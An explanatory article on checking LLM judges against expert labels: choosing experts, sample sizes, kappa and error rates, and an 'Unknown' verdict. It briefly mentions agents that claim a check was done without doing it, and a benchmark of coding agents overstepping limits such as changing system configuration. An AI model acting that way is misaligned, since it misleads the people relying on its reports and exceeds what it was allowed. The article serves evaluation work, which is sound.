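# Calibrating LLM Judges Against Human Experts, and the "Unknown" Verdict

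## What an LLM judge does and why it needs checking

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of an AI system against written criteria. Developers use judges to score benchmarks, to supply the reward when they train a new model, and to test a product before customers see it. They use judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals from dozens of occupations compared work from their own field, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. A judge is faster and cheaper, and developers can run it again after every change to the product. But a judge is sometimes wrong, and its wrong verdicts are hard to spot because they come with the same kind of fluent reason as its right ones. Someone therefore has to check its verdicts against those of people qualified to do the grading.

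### What goes in and what comes out

A judge's prompt contains the task given to the AI system, the system's output, and the rubric, which is the written grading instructions. Each separately graded statement in the rubric is a criterion. If the system is an agent, which works through many steps and calls software tools, the output is a transcript. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an Anthropic engineering post of January 9, 2026, defines a transcript as the complete record of an attempt, including messages, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. A developer may give the judge only part of this record, which can change what the judge is able to grade.

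Some prompts also contain a reference answer, which can reduce the judge's errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of 20 trials, it judged a wrong answer correct. In at least one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when given it alone, but the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and added its solution to the judge's prompt, the failures fell to 3 of 20.

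Depending on the prompt, an LLM judge can return a preference between two answers, a score for one answer, or a verdict on each criterion in a rubric. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used verdicts on single criteria: met, unmet or "cannot assess", with a short explanation. The judge can assess one criterion per request, or read the whole rubric at once and return a verdict on each criterion.

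Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent for an $80 refund. The agent asks for an email address and a billing postcode, the customer gives both, and the agent replies "Thanks, you're verified" and issues the refund. One criterion in the rubric is "the agent verified the customer's identity". The judge receives the messages and the tool log. The log shows that the agent called an identity-checking tool with that email and postcode, and that the tool returned a match before the refund went through. The judge returns a pass and cites the call, as a support manager with the same material would.

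Without the log, the same messages no longer settle the criterion. The agent may have checked the details against the account, or it may have written "you're verified" without checking anything. Anthropic makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent, whose transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked" when what counts is whether the database holds a reservation. A judge that can answer only pass or fail now has to give an unsupported grade, meaning one that the evidence does not settle. If it passes the agent, it is accepting the agent's own claim as proof, and if it fails the agent, it is assuming that no check happened because there is no record of one. Whichever grade is correct will be correct by luck. The evidence supports "Unknown", but the judge can give that answer only if the prompt allows it.

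### When a judge is the right tool

Some checks don't need a language model. When the log is available, a few lines of code can search it for the identity-checking call. In Anthropic's worked example of a refund conversation, code confirms that the agent called the tools for verifying identity, issuing a refund of at most $100 and sending a confirmation, and that the ticket ended up resolved. The judge assesses the statements that code cannot test, such as whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

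Anthropic's general rule is to grade with code where possible, with a language model where necessary or where flexibility helps, and with people sparingly, for extra validation. Code is quick, cheap and consistent, but it rejects valid work that takes an unexpected form. On CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grading code rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed that and several other faults, and made the software around the model less restrictive, it scored 95%. Expert grading is the standard against which the other two methods are checked, but it is too expensive to use on thousands of transcripts a week.

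A small change in the facts can mean that the identity check needs a judge instead of code. Suppose the agent never calls the dedicated tool, but opens the customer's account record and compares the postcode itself. A code check that searches for the tool's name would fail this transcript. A judge with the full log in its prompt could pass it, as a sensible manager would. Anthropic similarly warns against tests that require a fixed sequence of tool calls, and prefers to grade what the agent produced. That preference is harder to apply to identity checks, because a refund to an impostor can leave the same closed ticket as a refund to the real customer. The judge therefore needs the log to see how the agent reached that result.

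### Where the 80% figure comes from

The usual reason for trusting LLM judges is the finding by Zheng and colleagues of "over 80% agreement with humans". They gave six chatbots the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench, which covers writing, roleplay, maths, coding and other general uses, then had GPT-4 and 58 people choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the people 85% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties, so random guessing would score 50%. With ties counted, first-turn agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, where guessing would score 33%. GPT-4 still agreed with people as often as they agreed with one another, but both rates were well below 80%. Agreement rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better. The paper counts its labellers as experts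 because most were graduate students, but they were stating preferences about general chat, which is very different from a pharmacist judging whether a dose is correct.

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports the same kind of comparison with professionals. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 as judge agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, and telling it to act as an expert added four points in each field. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. When lay people were given the same questions, the judge agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields, which matches the earlier figure. The study is small, but the comparison is clean because only the raters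 changed.

The written reasons help explain the gap. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told the user what they likely had based on a couple of nonspecific symptoms. A dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates. GPT-4 tended to overlook problems like these and to repeat details from the answers. It also often treated longer answers as clearer, while the psychologists worried that too much information would confuse a client.

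The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of answers from four AI systems to questions in their own specialties, and three LLM judges compared the same pairs. Judges and physicians generally agreed on the best system but disagreed on the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians' and −1 means the reverse, the average was −0.200 for GPT-5.5, 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. These scores call for some caution, because with only four systems, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the score by about 0.33, and because OpenEvidence, whose product the physicians ranked first, ran the survey. The judges also used a bare prompt that nobody had revised against expert opinion, so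 the results show how strong models judge before calibration, which is a useful baseline for anyone about to deploy one.

An LLM judge can reach the same verdict as a human expert for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three models judged whether medical answers left out anything a patient needed. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. A developer who uses the judge's explanations to decide what to fix would therefore often make different changes from those the clinician thought were needed.

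On some expert tasks, judges can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. *GDPval*'s automated judge, which OpenAI trained for the purpose, agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, against 71% among the professionals themselves, though Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend the human graders. On research reports, the judge in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, more often than two experts agreed with each other, but the comparison covered only ten pairs of reports. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured jobs such as checking documentation, which leave little room for interpretation. Across 13 healthcare studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), the correlation between judges' scores and experts' ranged from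 0.40 to 0.94, with open-ended counselling near the bottom. Because results vary this much, a figure from someone else's task is weak evidence of how a judge will do on yours. *AI Consilium* (2026) also recommends checking each criterion separately, since a judge that matches physicians on factual completeness may not match them on safety.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

"Calibration" has two meanings in work on LLM judges. Calibration against experts means revising and checking a judge until its verdicts differ little from expert labels, which are qualified people's verdicts on the same items and criteria. Confidence calibration means that a judge's stated probabilities match how often it is right, so about nine in ten of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence should be correct.

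A judge can be well calibrated and still disagree with the experts. Suppose a judge sees conversations like the refund transcript without the log and returns "pass, 70% confident" on every one, and the agent really did run the check in 70% of them. The judge's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the shop can't use them to find out which customers went unchecked, and a manager who insists on evidence would not have passed any of these transcripts. A judge can also match the experts on nearly every item but be just as confident, at 99%, in its few mistakes as in everything else.

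Many judges don't give a probability. Rao and Callison-Burch tested language models that returned a verdict and an explanation. For comparison, they also ran Jev, a commercial model that returns only probabilities over the permitted answers. Its probabilities were well calibrated on pass-or-fail criteria, but Jev was still wrong on about a fifth of those criteria, judged by the human labels.

Their study also points to a problem with using one judge to check another. On all seven of their datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its error, compared with the roughly half expected if the models erred independently. Rao and Callison-Burch note that noisy labels or a shared habit of grading low could produce the higher agreement among judges. Either way,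 a second model's agreement is weak evidence that the first is right.

Raw agreement with experts can also mislead. In one test in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge assessing whether descriptions were faithful matched the author's labels on 102 of 105 responses. It had called every response faithful and missed all three inaccuracies. A program that always answered "faithful" would have scored the same, so agreement needs better measures than a percentage.

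### Anthropic's advice and the untested part of it

Anthropic's post recommends that developers calibrate a judge closely with human experts until there is little divergence between them. Developers should also let the judge decline to decide, for example by telling it to return "Unknown" when it lacks enough information. They should write a clear, structured rubric and use a separate, isolated judge to grade each dimension. Once the system is robust, occasional human review is enough.

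The order matters because the saving in the last step depends on the work in the first. The post doesn't give a figure for "little divergence" or a test for "robust", so a team has to choose both. It does offer a useful standard for the task being judged, which is that two experts working independently should reach the same verdict, and it warns that vague rubrics give inconsistent judgments. "The agent verified the customer's identity" may well fail that standard, because one manager would accept an email address and a postcode, while another would want a code sent to the customer's phone.

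Each criterion can be given its own judge because a good impression on one criterion can influence the scores on the others. Psychologists have documented this halo effect in human raters for a century, and Rao and Callison-Burch cite related effects in language models. In the refund case, a warm, well-written reply should not help the agent pass the identity check, and a judge whose prompt contains only that check has less opportunity to let the writing affect its verdict.

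Of Anthropic's recommendations, letting the judge answer "Unknown" has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic presents it as a way to avoid hallucinations, which here means grades the judge makes up without evidence. The reasoning is plausible, since a judge that can't see the tool log should not have to guess between pass and fail. But the option helps only if the judge uses it on the right transcripts. A judge that takes "Thanks, you're verified" as proof will still return a pass. Another might start answering "Unknown" even when the log is in the prompt, and send the manager many transcripts that didn't need a second review. Anthropic reports no experiment showing how often either happens, so the advice has to be tested on evidence from other sources.

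## Collecting expert labels to check the judge against

A developer needs a set of expert labels to find out how often a judge is wrong, and every later measurement depends on that set. If it contains only five failures, no formula can reliably estimate how many failures the judge catches. If the experts saw a tool log that the judge never receives, some of the judge's apparent errors will be due to missing evidence.

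### Who counts as an expert

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Hamel Husain, who has helped over 30 companies set up evaluations, advises teams to find the one or two people whose judgment decides whether the product is good enough. This might be the director of customer service for a support chatbot, or a psychologist for a mental health assistant. He warns that developers often act as the expert themselves or ask their boss to. The expert is valuable partly because she applies unwritten standards, which become explicit when she has to pass or fail real conversations and give a reason each time.

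When the work needs a licence or a degree, a team can set formal requirements for its experts. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals for *PRBench*, Scale AI's benchmark of legal and financial questions. The lawyers held a JD (the American law degree) or its foreign equivalent, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years' experience. Scale AI checked their CVs, tested them, and let them contribute only on topics within their expertise.

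Many published figures for "human agreement" come from people other than experts. *ProactBench* (2026) used crowd workers and lists this among its limitations. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), the raters were the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models, and the paper reports the judge's agreement with each group separately. Separate reporting matters because agreement can vary by group. Szymanski and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with lay people far more often than with dietitians or psychologists, so combining the groups would have overstated its agreement with experts.

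### Which items to label

A random sample of real traffic shows what the judge will normally grade, but it may contain very few failures. If 5% of refund conversations fail the identity check, 100 random transcripts will include about five failures, and a judge that misses all of them still agrees with the experts 95% of the time.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which language models checked BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that differ in grammaticality. About 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. The models agreed with the majority of human raters on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while one person working alone found 47%.

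SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, a step-by-step guide to checking judges, recommends labelling about 50 passes and 50 fails, even where real failures are rare. Complaints and reversed refunds are good places to look for the failures. The developer can also use a draft judge to select candidates. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), human annotators labelled equal numbers of claims that one judge had called supported and claims it had called unsupported.

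Sampling transcripts by the judge's verdict is convenient, but it can underrepresent the failures the judge misses. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 transcripts and fails 100, of which 80 are real failures. The 900 it passes include another 45 real failures, so it catches 80 of 125, or 64%. An expert then labels all 100 fails and a random 100 of the passes. She finds the same 80 failures among the fails but only about five among the passes, so the judge seems to catch 80 of 85, or 94%. Counting each label from the passes nine times corrects this, since the expert labeled only one in nine of them.

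The sample also needs variety. Husain lists the product's features, the situations it has to handle and the kinds of people who use it, then looks for examples of each combination. Where real conversations are missing, he has a language model write the customer's message and runs it through the actual product, so the replies are genuine. For the refund agent, the situations might include a customer who gives an old postcode, a customer who gives somebody else's email address, and an outage of the identity tool. Some cases should be borderline, to show where experts draw the line. But if most are borderline, the judge will look worse than it is on ordinary traffic.

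If the shop combines several criteria into one result, the experts should label that result as well. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors* checks final labels because a judge can get most of its small decisions right while the rule for combining them is wrong.

### How many labels

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a Google tutorial, asks for 30 to 50 labelled samples plus 15 to 20 fresh ones for a final test. It also claims that 30 labels from an expert are "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts, but gives no data for either number. Husain starts with about 30 and continues until he stops seeing new kinds of failure. This rule of thumb comes from his consulting work, and 30 transcripts may well reveal the common failures without showing how often a judge catches them. For measuring the judge, SkillsMP suggests about 100 labels and warns that the uncertainty becomes wide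 below 60.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has a firmer basis. It proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, and the researchers repeatedly resampled existing datasets to see how many items the test needed. The test needed 100 to 150 items at the stricter of two settings and about half as many at the looser one. On three datasets, the model failed the test no matter how many items they used.

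The table shows how much a result can differ from the judge's true rate because of sampling alone. The ranges are 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Labels used in the check | Judge agrees on 90% of all items | Judge catches 80% of fails; half the items are fails | Judge catches 80% of fails; a tenth of the items are fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74–97% | 55–93% (12 of 15) | only 3 fails |
| 100 | 83–94% | 67–89% (40 of 50) | 49–94% (8 of 10) |
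| 300 | 86–93% | 73–86% (120 of 150) | 63–90% (24 of 30) |

Thirty expert labels are enough to show that a judge is badly wrong, but not to tell a good judge from a mediocre one. Balancing passes and fails in a set of 100 labels helps more than expanding the set to 300. A balanced set of 100 has 50 fails, so it measures the share of fails the judge catches slightly better than a set of 300 with only 30 fails.

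These ranges assume independent items. Twenty criteria graded on one transcript give less evidence than twenty transcripts, because a single misreading of the log can make several verdicts wrong. Each subgroup the developer wants a figure for also needs its own labels. *ProactBench* considered its roughly four items per combination of model and trigger too few to calculate agreement for each model.

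A more principled approach is to decide first how precise the answer has to be. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that little guidance exists on this question. In its method, the judge grades every item and people grade a subsample, whose labels are used to correct the judge's average. The paper derives the number of human ratings from the size of the effect a study needs to detect, and assigns more of them to the types of item where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. The method is designed to estimate how good the product is. A team that wants to know whether to trust the judge on single transcripts still needs enough passing and failing transcripts to measure both kinds of error.

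### One expert or several

Husain prefers a single expert. Willison (2024), summarising the guide on his blog, says the reason is consistency. Chrome for Developers warns that a judge built on one person's labels will inherit that person's biases, and prefers a majority vote of three experts.

A judge's measured agreement with experts can depend a lot on which expert labels the claims. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, two annotators agreed on 87.8% of 49 shared claims, which the researchers considered enough for each to continue labeling alone. GPT-5.2 then agreed with the first annotator on 82.4% of claims and with the second on 94.1%. Some of the gap may be chance, because the two comparisons used different claims. But GPT-5.2 also rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, which the researchers attributed to its stricter reading of borderline cases.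 A team with only one of these annotators would not have known that the other would give a different agreement rate.

In simulations by Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, 2025), moving from one rater per item to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. With one rater, the decision to allow or block an item differed from the decision of the whole rater population 30% of the time. However, the simulated raters were designed to disagree a lot, and two managers applying a clear criterion would probably disagree less.

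To reduce the labelling work, a second expert can label only part of the set. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 responses and another labelled 100 of the same responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. That took 420 labels instead of 640 and still showed how well the two experts agreed. SkillsMP suggests having two annotators label 20 to 50 items and resolve their differences before going on. A team with only one expert can follow Chrome's suggestion and ask her to relabel a random tenth of the items a week later. If her new labels differ from her old ones, the criterion is not stable enough to give to a judge.

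### Dividing the labels into three sets

SkillsMP uses 10–20% of the labelled items as examples in the judge's prompt, 40–45% as a development set and 40–45% as a held-out set. The examples should be clear passes and fails. The developer runs the judge on the development set, reads its disagreements with the expert labels and changes the prompt, repeating this as often as necessary. The developer runs the judge on the held-out set only once, at the end, because repeatedly adjusting the prompt after looking at those results would fit it to those items.

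With 100 labels, this leaves about 40 for the final check, of which perhaps 20 are fails. SkillsMP's target is for a judge to catch over 90% of fails, with 80% as the minimum. If the judge catches 18 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so the team can't tell whether it meets even the minimum. Chrome's held-out set is even smaller, at 15 to 20 labels. A team that divides its labels the same way needs about 250 in total to have 100 for the final check.

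Closely related items also have to go in the same set. If a developer generates ten conversations from one template and splits them between the sets, the held-out score will partly measure how well the prompt handles that template. The score must also exclude any item that appears as an example in the prompt, because the judge has already seen its answer.

### Why experts should label first and talk later

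To save time, Chrome for Developers suggests having a language model draft the labels and reasons and experts correct them. But an expert who reads "Pass: the agent confirmed the customer's email" may accept it and overlook a missing check she would have noticed on her own. If the same model later serves as the judge, its agreement with her will rise even though the model is no better at judging. Drafted labels may be good enough for the examples in the prompt, but the held-out set needs labels from experts who haven't seen the judge's verdicts or each other's.

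After labeling, the experts can compare their reasons. Sometimes one of them has made an error, such as overlooking the identity-checking call in a long log, and she corrects her label. Sometimes the criterion is vague, as when two managers want different proof of identity. The shop then has to choose a rule and rewrite the criterion, and both experts label the affected items again.

Some disagreements remain even after a careful rewrite. Two managers may read the same reply, agree on what "explained the refund clearly" means, and still differ over whether three short sentences were enough for this customer. Each might admit that the other's answer is reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* traces such cases to ambiguity, where the rater has too little context, and vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. Pressing the managers until one gives in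 would hide the fact that the item had two defensible answers. A team should also keep the original labels after any discussion, since only those show how far the experts agreed independently.

### What it means when a judge matches the experts

In *PRBench*, the judge agreed with experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. On 101 tasks, two experts and three candidate judges marked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion in the rubric. At the benchmark's average of nearly 18 criteria per task, each gave around 3,500 verdicts. Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two experts scored 0.589 with each other. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.605 with the experts, o4-mini 0.603 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.535. The researchers chose o4-mini because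 it was cheaper.

So on these criteria, o4-mini disagreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did. The comparison is fair because Akyürek and colleagues compared each judge with one expert at a time. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) instead compared its judge with the average of three people's ratings, and found that the judge agreed with that average more than the people agreed with one another. Its researchers say this is probably because averaging removes individual noise, an advantage missing when single raters were compared with one another.

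Agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other doesn't show that the judge is usually right. Suppose two experts each mislabel 10% of items, independently of each other. They will agree 82% of the time, while a perfect judge would agree with either of them 90% of the time. If a judge's mistakes are independent of theirs and it reaches only 82%, it makes about as many mistakes as a single expert. Different experts are also likely to make different mistakes, which a second opinion can catch, while a judge may repeat the same mistake across thousands of transcripts.

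The experts' agreement with each other was 0.589, just short of the 0.61 that Chrome for Developers wants from experts before anyone builds a judge. Its advice would be to fix the rubric. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports agreement of 0.52 between the judge and a human and 0.54 between two humans, and concludes that much of the difficulty lay in the fine distinctions the task required. That seems right, but it means the judge's agreement matches the humans' partly because a hard or unclear criterion limits both.

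*PRBench* also made the judge's job easier by requiring its experts to write criteria that were objective, tested one thing each and contained all the information needed to grade them. Independent experts separately checked the criteria and agreed with them 93.9% of the time. A judge can check whether an answer cites a particular tax rule without determining whether the rule applies, because an expert has already decided that. A judge can't be expected to do as well with a rubric that says only "the legal advice is sound."

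### When more than one answer is right

All of these comparisons assume that each item has one correct label. Guerdan and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, studied what happens when it doesn't. They call it rating indeterminacy when a rater could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Most labelling forms allow only one, so a rater who finds both "pass" and "fail" reasonable has to pick. People and language models may tend to pick differently, and the usual agreement score counts this as an error by the judge.

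Suppose a shop's managers label 100 refund transcripts. In 40 the agent clearly verified the customer, in 20 the agent clearly didn't, and in the other 40 a reasonable manager could go either way. Because the managers have to choose pass or fail, they give the agent the benefit of the doubt and pass all 40 open transcripts. Judge A grades the 60 clear transcripts correctly but fails the 40 open ones. Judge B passes the open ones but also passes ten of the 20 clear failures. A agrees with the managers' labels on 60% of transcripts and B on 90%, so the shop picks B, even though it passes agents who clearly didn't verify the customer. If the managers had instead marked every verdict they found acceptable, A's verdict would have been acceptable on all 100 transcripts and B's on 90.

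Collecting more single answers doesn't solve this. Suppose 70% of managers pass a transcript and 30% fail it. It could be that 70% think only a pass is right and 30% think only a fail is right. It could also be that 40% think only a pass is right, while the other 60% accept both and split evenly when made to choose. The recorded labels are identical, but the share of managers who would accept a fail is 30% in the first case and 60% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues write this relation as O = F(Eθ), where θ is the share of raters who hold each set of acceptable answers, E describes their slips, F describes how they pick one answer from a set, and O is the resulting distribution of labels. They prove that, even with no slips, θ can be worked out from O only if the form has an option for every possible set. For a pass-or-fail criterion, that means adding a third option for "both are reasonable".

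The finished paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tested the idea on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial models. The standard method chose judges that performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets, the researchers' term for sets of acceptable answers. In an example from Guerdan's code repository for the paper, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked only fourth under the standard method.

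The team still has to turn the response sets into decisions, and the framework makes that choice explicit. The team sets a threshold, such as counting a transcript as a failure when more than a third of managers include "fail" among their acceptable answers. A cautious shop can set the threshold low. The 31% figure depends on accepting this method, because the researchers scored the judges against decisions made from response sets. If the shop's policy is to give agents the benefit of the doubt, the managers' single answers already reflect it, and the team needs to tell Judge A about it.

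The extra work seems modest. Guerdan thinks that on yes-or-no questions, marking both answers may be easier than struggling to choose one, though it could take longer when there are many options, and he says more research is needed. A team that already has single-answer labels can have raters label about 100 items both ways, then use those labels to estimate the missing answer sets for the rest.

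### Experts need an "Unknown" option too

If a form has no separate option for uncertainty, it can be impossible to tell from the labels which judge is best. Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people rated for toxicity, combines "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so nobody can tell what share of the raters who gave that answer might also have accepted "toxic". In the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges under different assumptions about that share. At 20%, the judge that the standard method selected, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was the best. At 30%, Mistral Small made the same decisions as the raters 84% of the time and Claude only 55%.

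A form for experts should also have separate options for "both are reasonable" and "Unknown". An expert can have the complete log and still find two answers defensible, and more evidence won't help with that. "Unknown" is for missing evidence, and the expert should note what would settle the criterion, such as the result of the identity check. From that note, the developer can see that the log needs to be in the prompt. When an expert chooses "both are reasonable", the cause is either the wording of the criterion or a real difference of opinion.

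The experts' "Unknown" labels are useful only if the experts grade from exactly what the judge receives. Husain's guide recommends showing experts extra context, including details about the user and a way to search a database. This helps them decide whether the product worked, but it makes their labels unsuitable for checking a judge that receives less. Suppose a manager looks up the account, sees that the check ran, and labels the transcript a pass. If a judge without the log answers "Unknown", the comparison counts that as wrong, even though it is the right verdict on the judge's evidence. If the judge guesses "pass" instead, the comparison counts an unsupported grade as correct.

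When the judge and the expert work from the same material and have the same options, the judge's "Unknown" is justified if the expert also answers "Unknown", and needless if the expert could give a pass or a fail. If the judge gives a grade where the expert answers "Unknown", the grade is unsupported, even if the agent turns out to have run the check.

A team that also wants to know whether the agent really checked can collect two labels from the same manager. She first grades the transcript as the judge sees it, without the log, then opens the log and grades the transcript again. The team checks the judge against the first label, and compares the two labels to see how many answers the log would supply.

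Transcripts that experts would mark "Unknown" may be as rare in a random sample as failures, so the team may have to make some by removing the log from transcripts where experts need it to reach a verdict. Different managers need to label these shortened copies, because those who labelled the originals would remember what the log contained.

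## Measuring agreement, strictness and error

Once a judge and the experts have graded the same items, four counts are enough to calculate most of the usual measures. Suppose the shop's managers label 200 refund transcripts on the identity check, passing 140 and failing 60. The judge then grades the same transcripts from the same evidence.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
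| Experts pass | 133 | 7 | 140 |
| Experts fail | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Total | 157 | 43 | 200 |

The judge made 31 errors, and in 24 of them it passed an agent who hadn't verified the customer. The judge can look good or bad depending on which measure the team reports. The formulas below assume that every item gets a pass or fail, since Unknown verdicts must be counted separately.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

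Raw agreement is the share of items on which the judge and the experts give the same verdict:

raw agreement = (both pass + both fail) / all items = (133 + 36) / 200 = 84.5%

This includes matches that would happen anyway: a judge that passed everything would score 70% here.

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two sides reached:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each side gave verdicts independently at its own pass rate. The managers pass 70% of transcripts and the judge passes 78.5%, so by chance both would pass 0.70 × 0.785 = 54.95% and both would fail 0.30 × 0.215 = 6.45%. Pe is therefore 61.4%, and kappa is (0.845 − 0.614) / (1 − 0.614), or about 0.60.

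Kappa can change with the share of bad transcripts, even if the judge behaves the same way. Suppose a judge passes 95% of good transcripts and fails 60% of bad ones. If half of the transcripts are bad, kappa is 0.55. If 5% are bad, kappa falls to 0.44, although raw agreement rises to 93%.

In real data the drop can be much larger. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on file reading, but −0.01 on system configuration changes and −0.02 on resource exhaustion, two categories where violations were rare. The paper attributes the negative values to the "prevalence paradox", in which nearly every item belongs to one class, so chance agreement is already close to 100% and a few disagreements push kappa below zero.

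That explanation is too generous to the judge. With two possible verdicts and very few violations, kappa is negative only if the judge and the annotators flagged almost none of the same items. Either the judge misses the rare violations or the set contains too few to tell whether it does. In both cases, high raw agreement doesn't show that the judge can detect violations.

Some researchers switch to coefficients less sensitive to skewed data. Instead of kappa, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 alongside raw agreement among its annotators. PABAK assumes that both verdicts are equally common. For pass-or-fail labels it equals twice the raw agreement, minus 1, so it depends only on observed agreement, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) notes. AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement. Neither coefficient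 is a safe check on a judge. If experts pass 92.5% of items, a judge that passes everything scores 0.85 on PABAK and 0.92 on AC1, but 0 on kappa.

### Weighted kappa for ordered scores

Suppose managers and judge score "explained the refund clearly" from 1 to 5. Plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements by their size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

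Linear weights penalize a disagreement by the distance between the two scores, and quadratic weights by the square of that distance. Quadratic weights therefore penalize a three-point difference nine times as much as a one-point difference.

Weighted kappa measures how close the judge's scores are to the experts', but it can be high even when the judge is consistently too strict. Suppose the experts use the scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, and the judge always gives one point less. The average squared difference between their scores is 1, and it would be 3.5 if the judge's scores were shuffled at random. Quadratic weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71, even though the judge never gave the right score.

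Skewed data also cause problems for weighted kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, two sets of ratings for the form of a summary matched exactly on 78.6% of items and never differed by more than a point. Weighted kappa was still −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. For a count with well-spread values, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

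### The true-pass and true-fail rates

No version of kappa shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. For that the team needs two rates:

true-pass rate = items both pass / items experts pass = 133 / 140 = 95%

true-fail rate = items both fail / items experts fail = 36 / 60 = 60%

Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. Chrome for Developers treats a fail as the event to detect, so its "recall" is the true-fail rate. This rate matters most to the shop because it measures how often the judge detects that an agent skipped the check. Despite 84.5% agreement, this judge misses two in five of those cases.

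The two rates stay the same when the mix of passes and fails changes, as long as the judge treats each kind of item as before. But they don't show how far to trust a single verdict. In the labelled set, 36 of the judge's 43 fail verdicts (84%) were right. If 5% of agents skipped the check, only 39% of the judge's fail verdicts would be right, because good transcripts would far outnumber bad ones and most of the fail verdicts would be on good ones.

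Teams often want one number for choosing between judges, and many use F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are right with the share of real cases caught. In the example, F1 is 0.70 if a fail is the event to detect and 0.90 if a pass is. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend Youden's J instead:

J = true-pass rate + true-fail rate − 1 = 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55

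Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, ranks judges in the same order as J and is 77.5% here. J is also the fraction of a real improvement that appears in the judge's pass rate. If the agent's true pass rate rises by ten points, this judge's pass rate will rise by only 5.5 points. However, a judge with the two rates reversed, at 60% and 95%, also has a J of 0.55, and the shop would see very different errors from it.

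### A study of 14 judges that missed most errors

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore. They had 14 models each write comments on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, to help the students fix them. Each model then judged whether the comments from all 14 were valid. People labelled the comments from six of the models, nearly 6,000 in total. Labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours.

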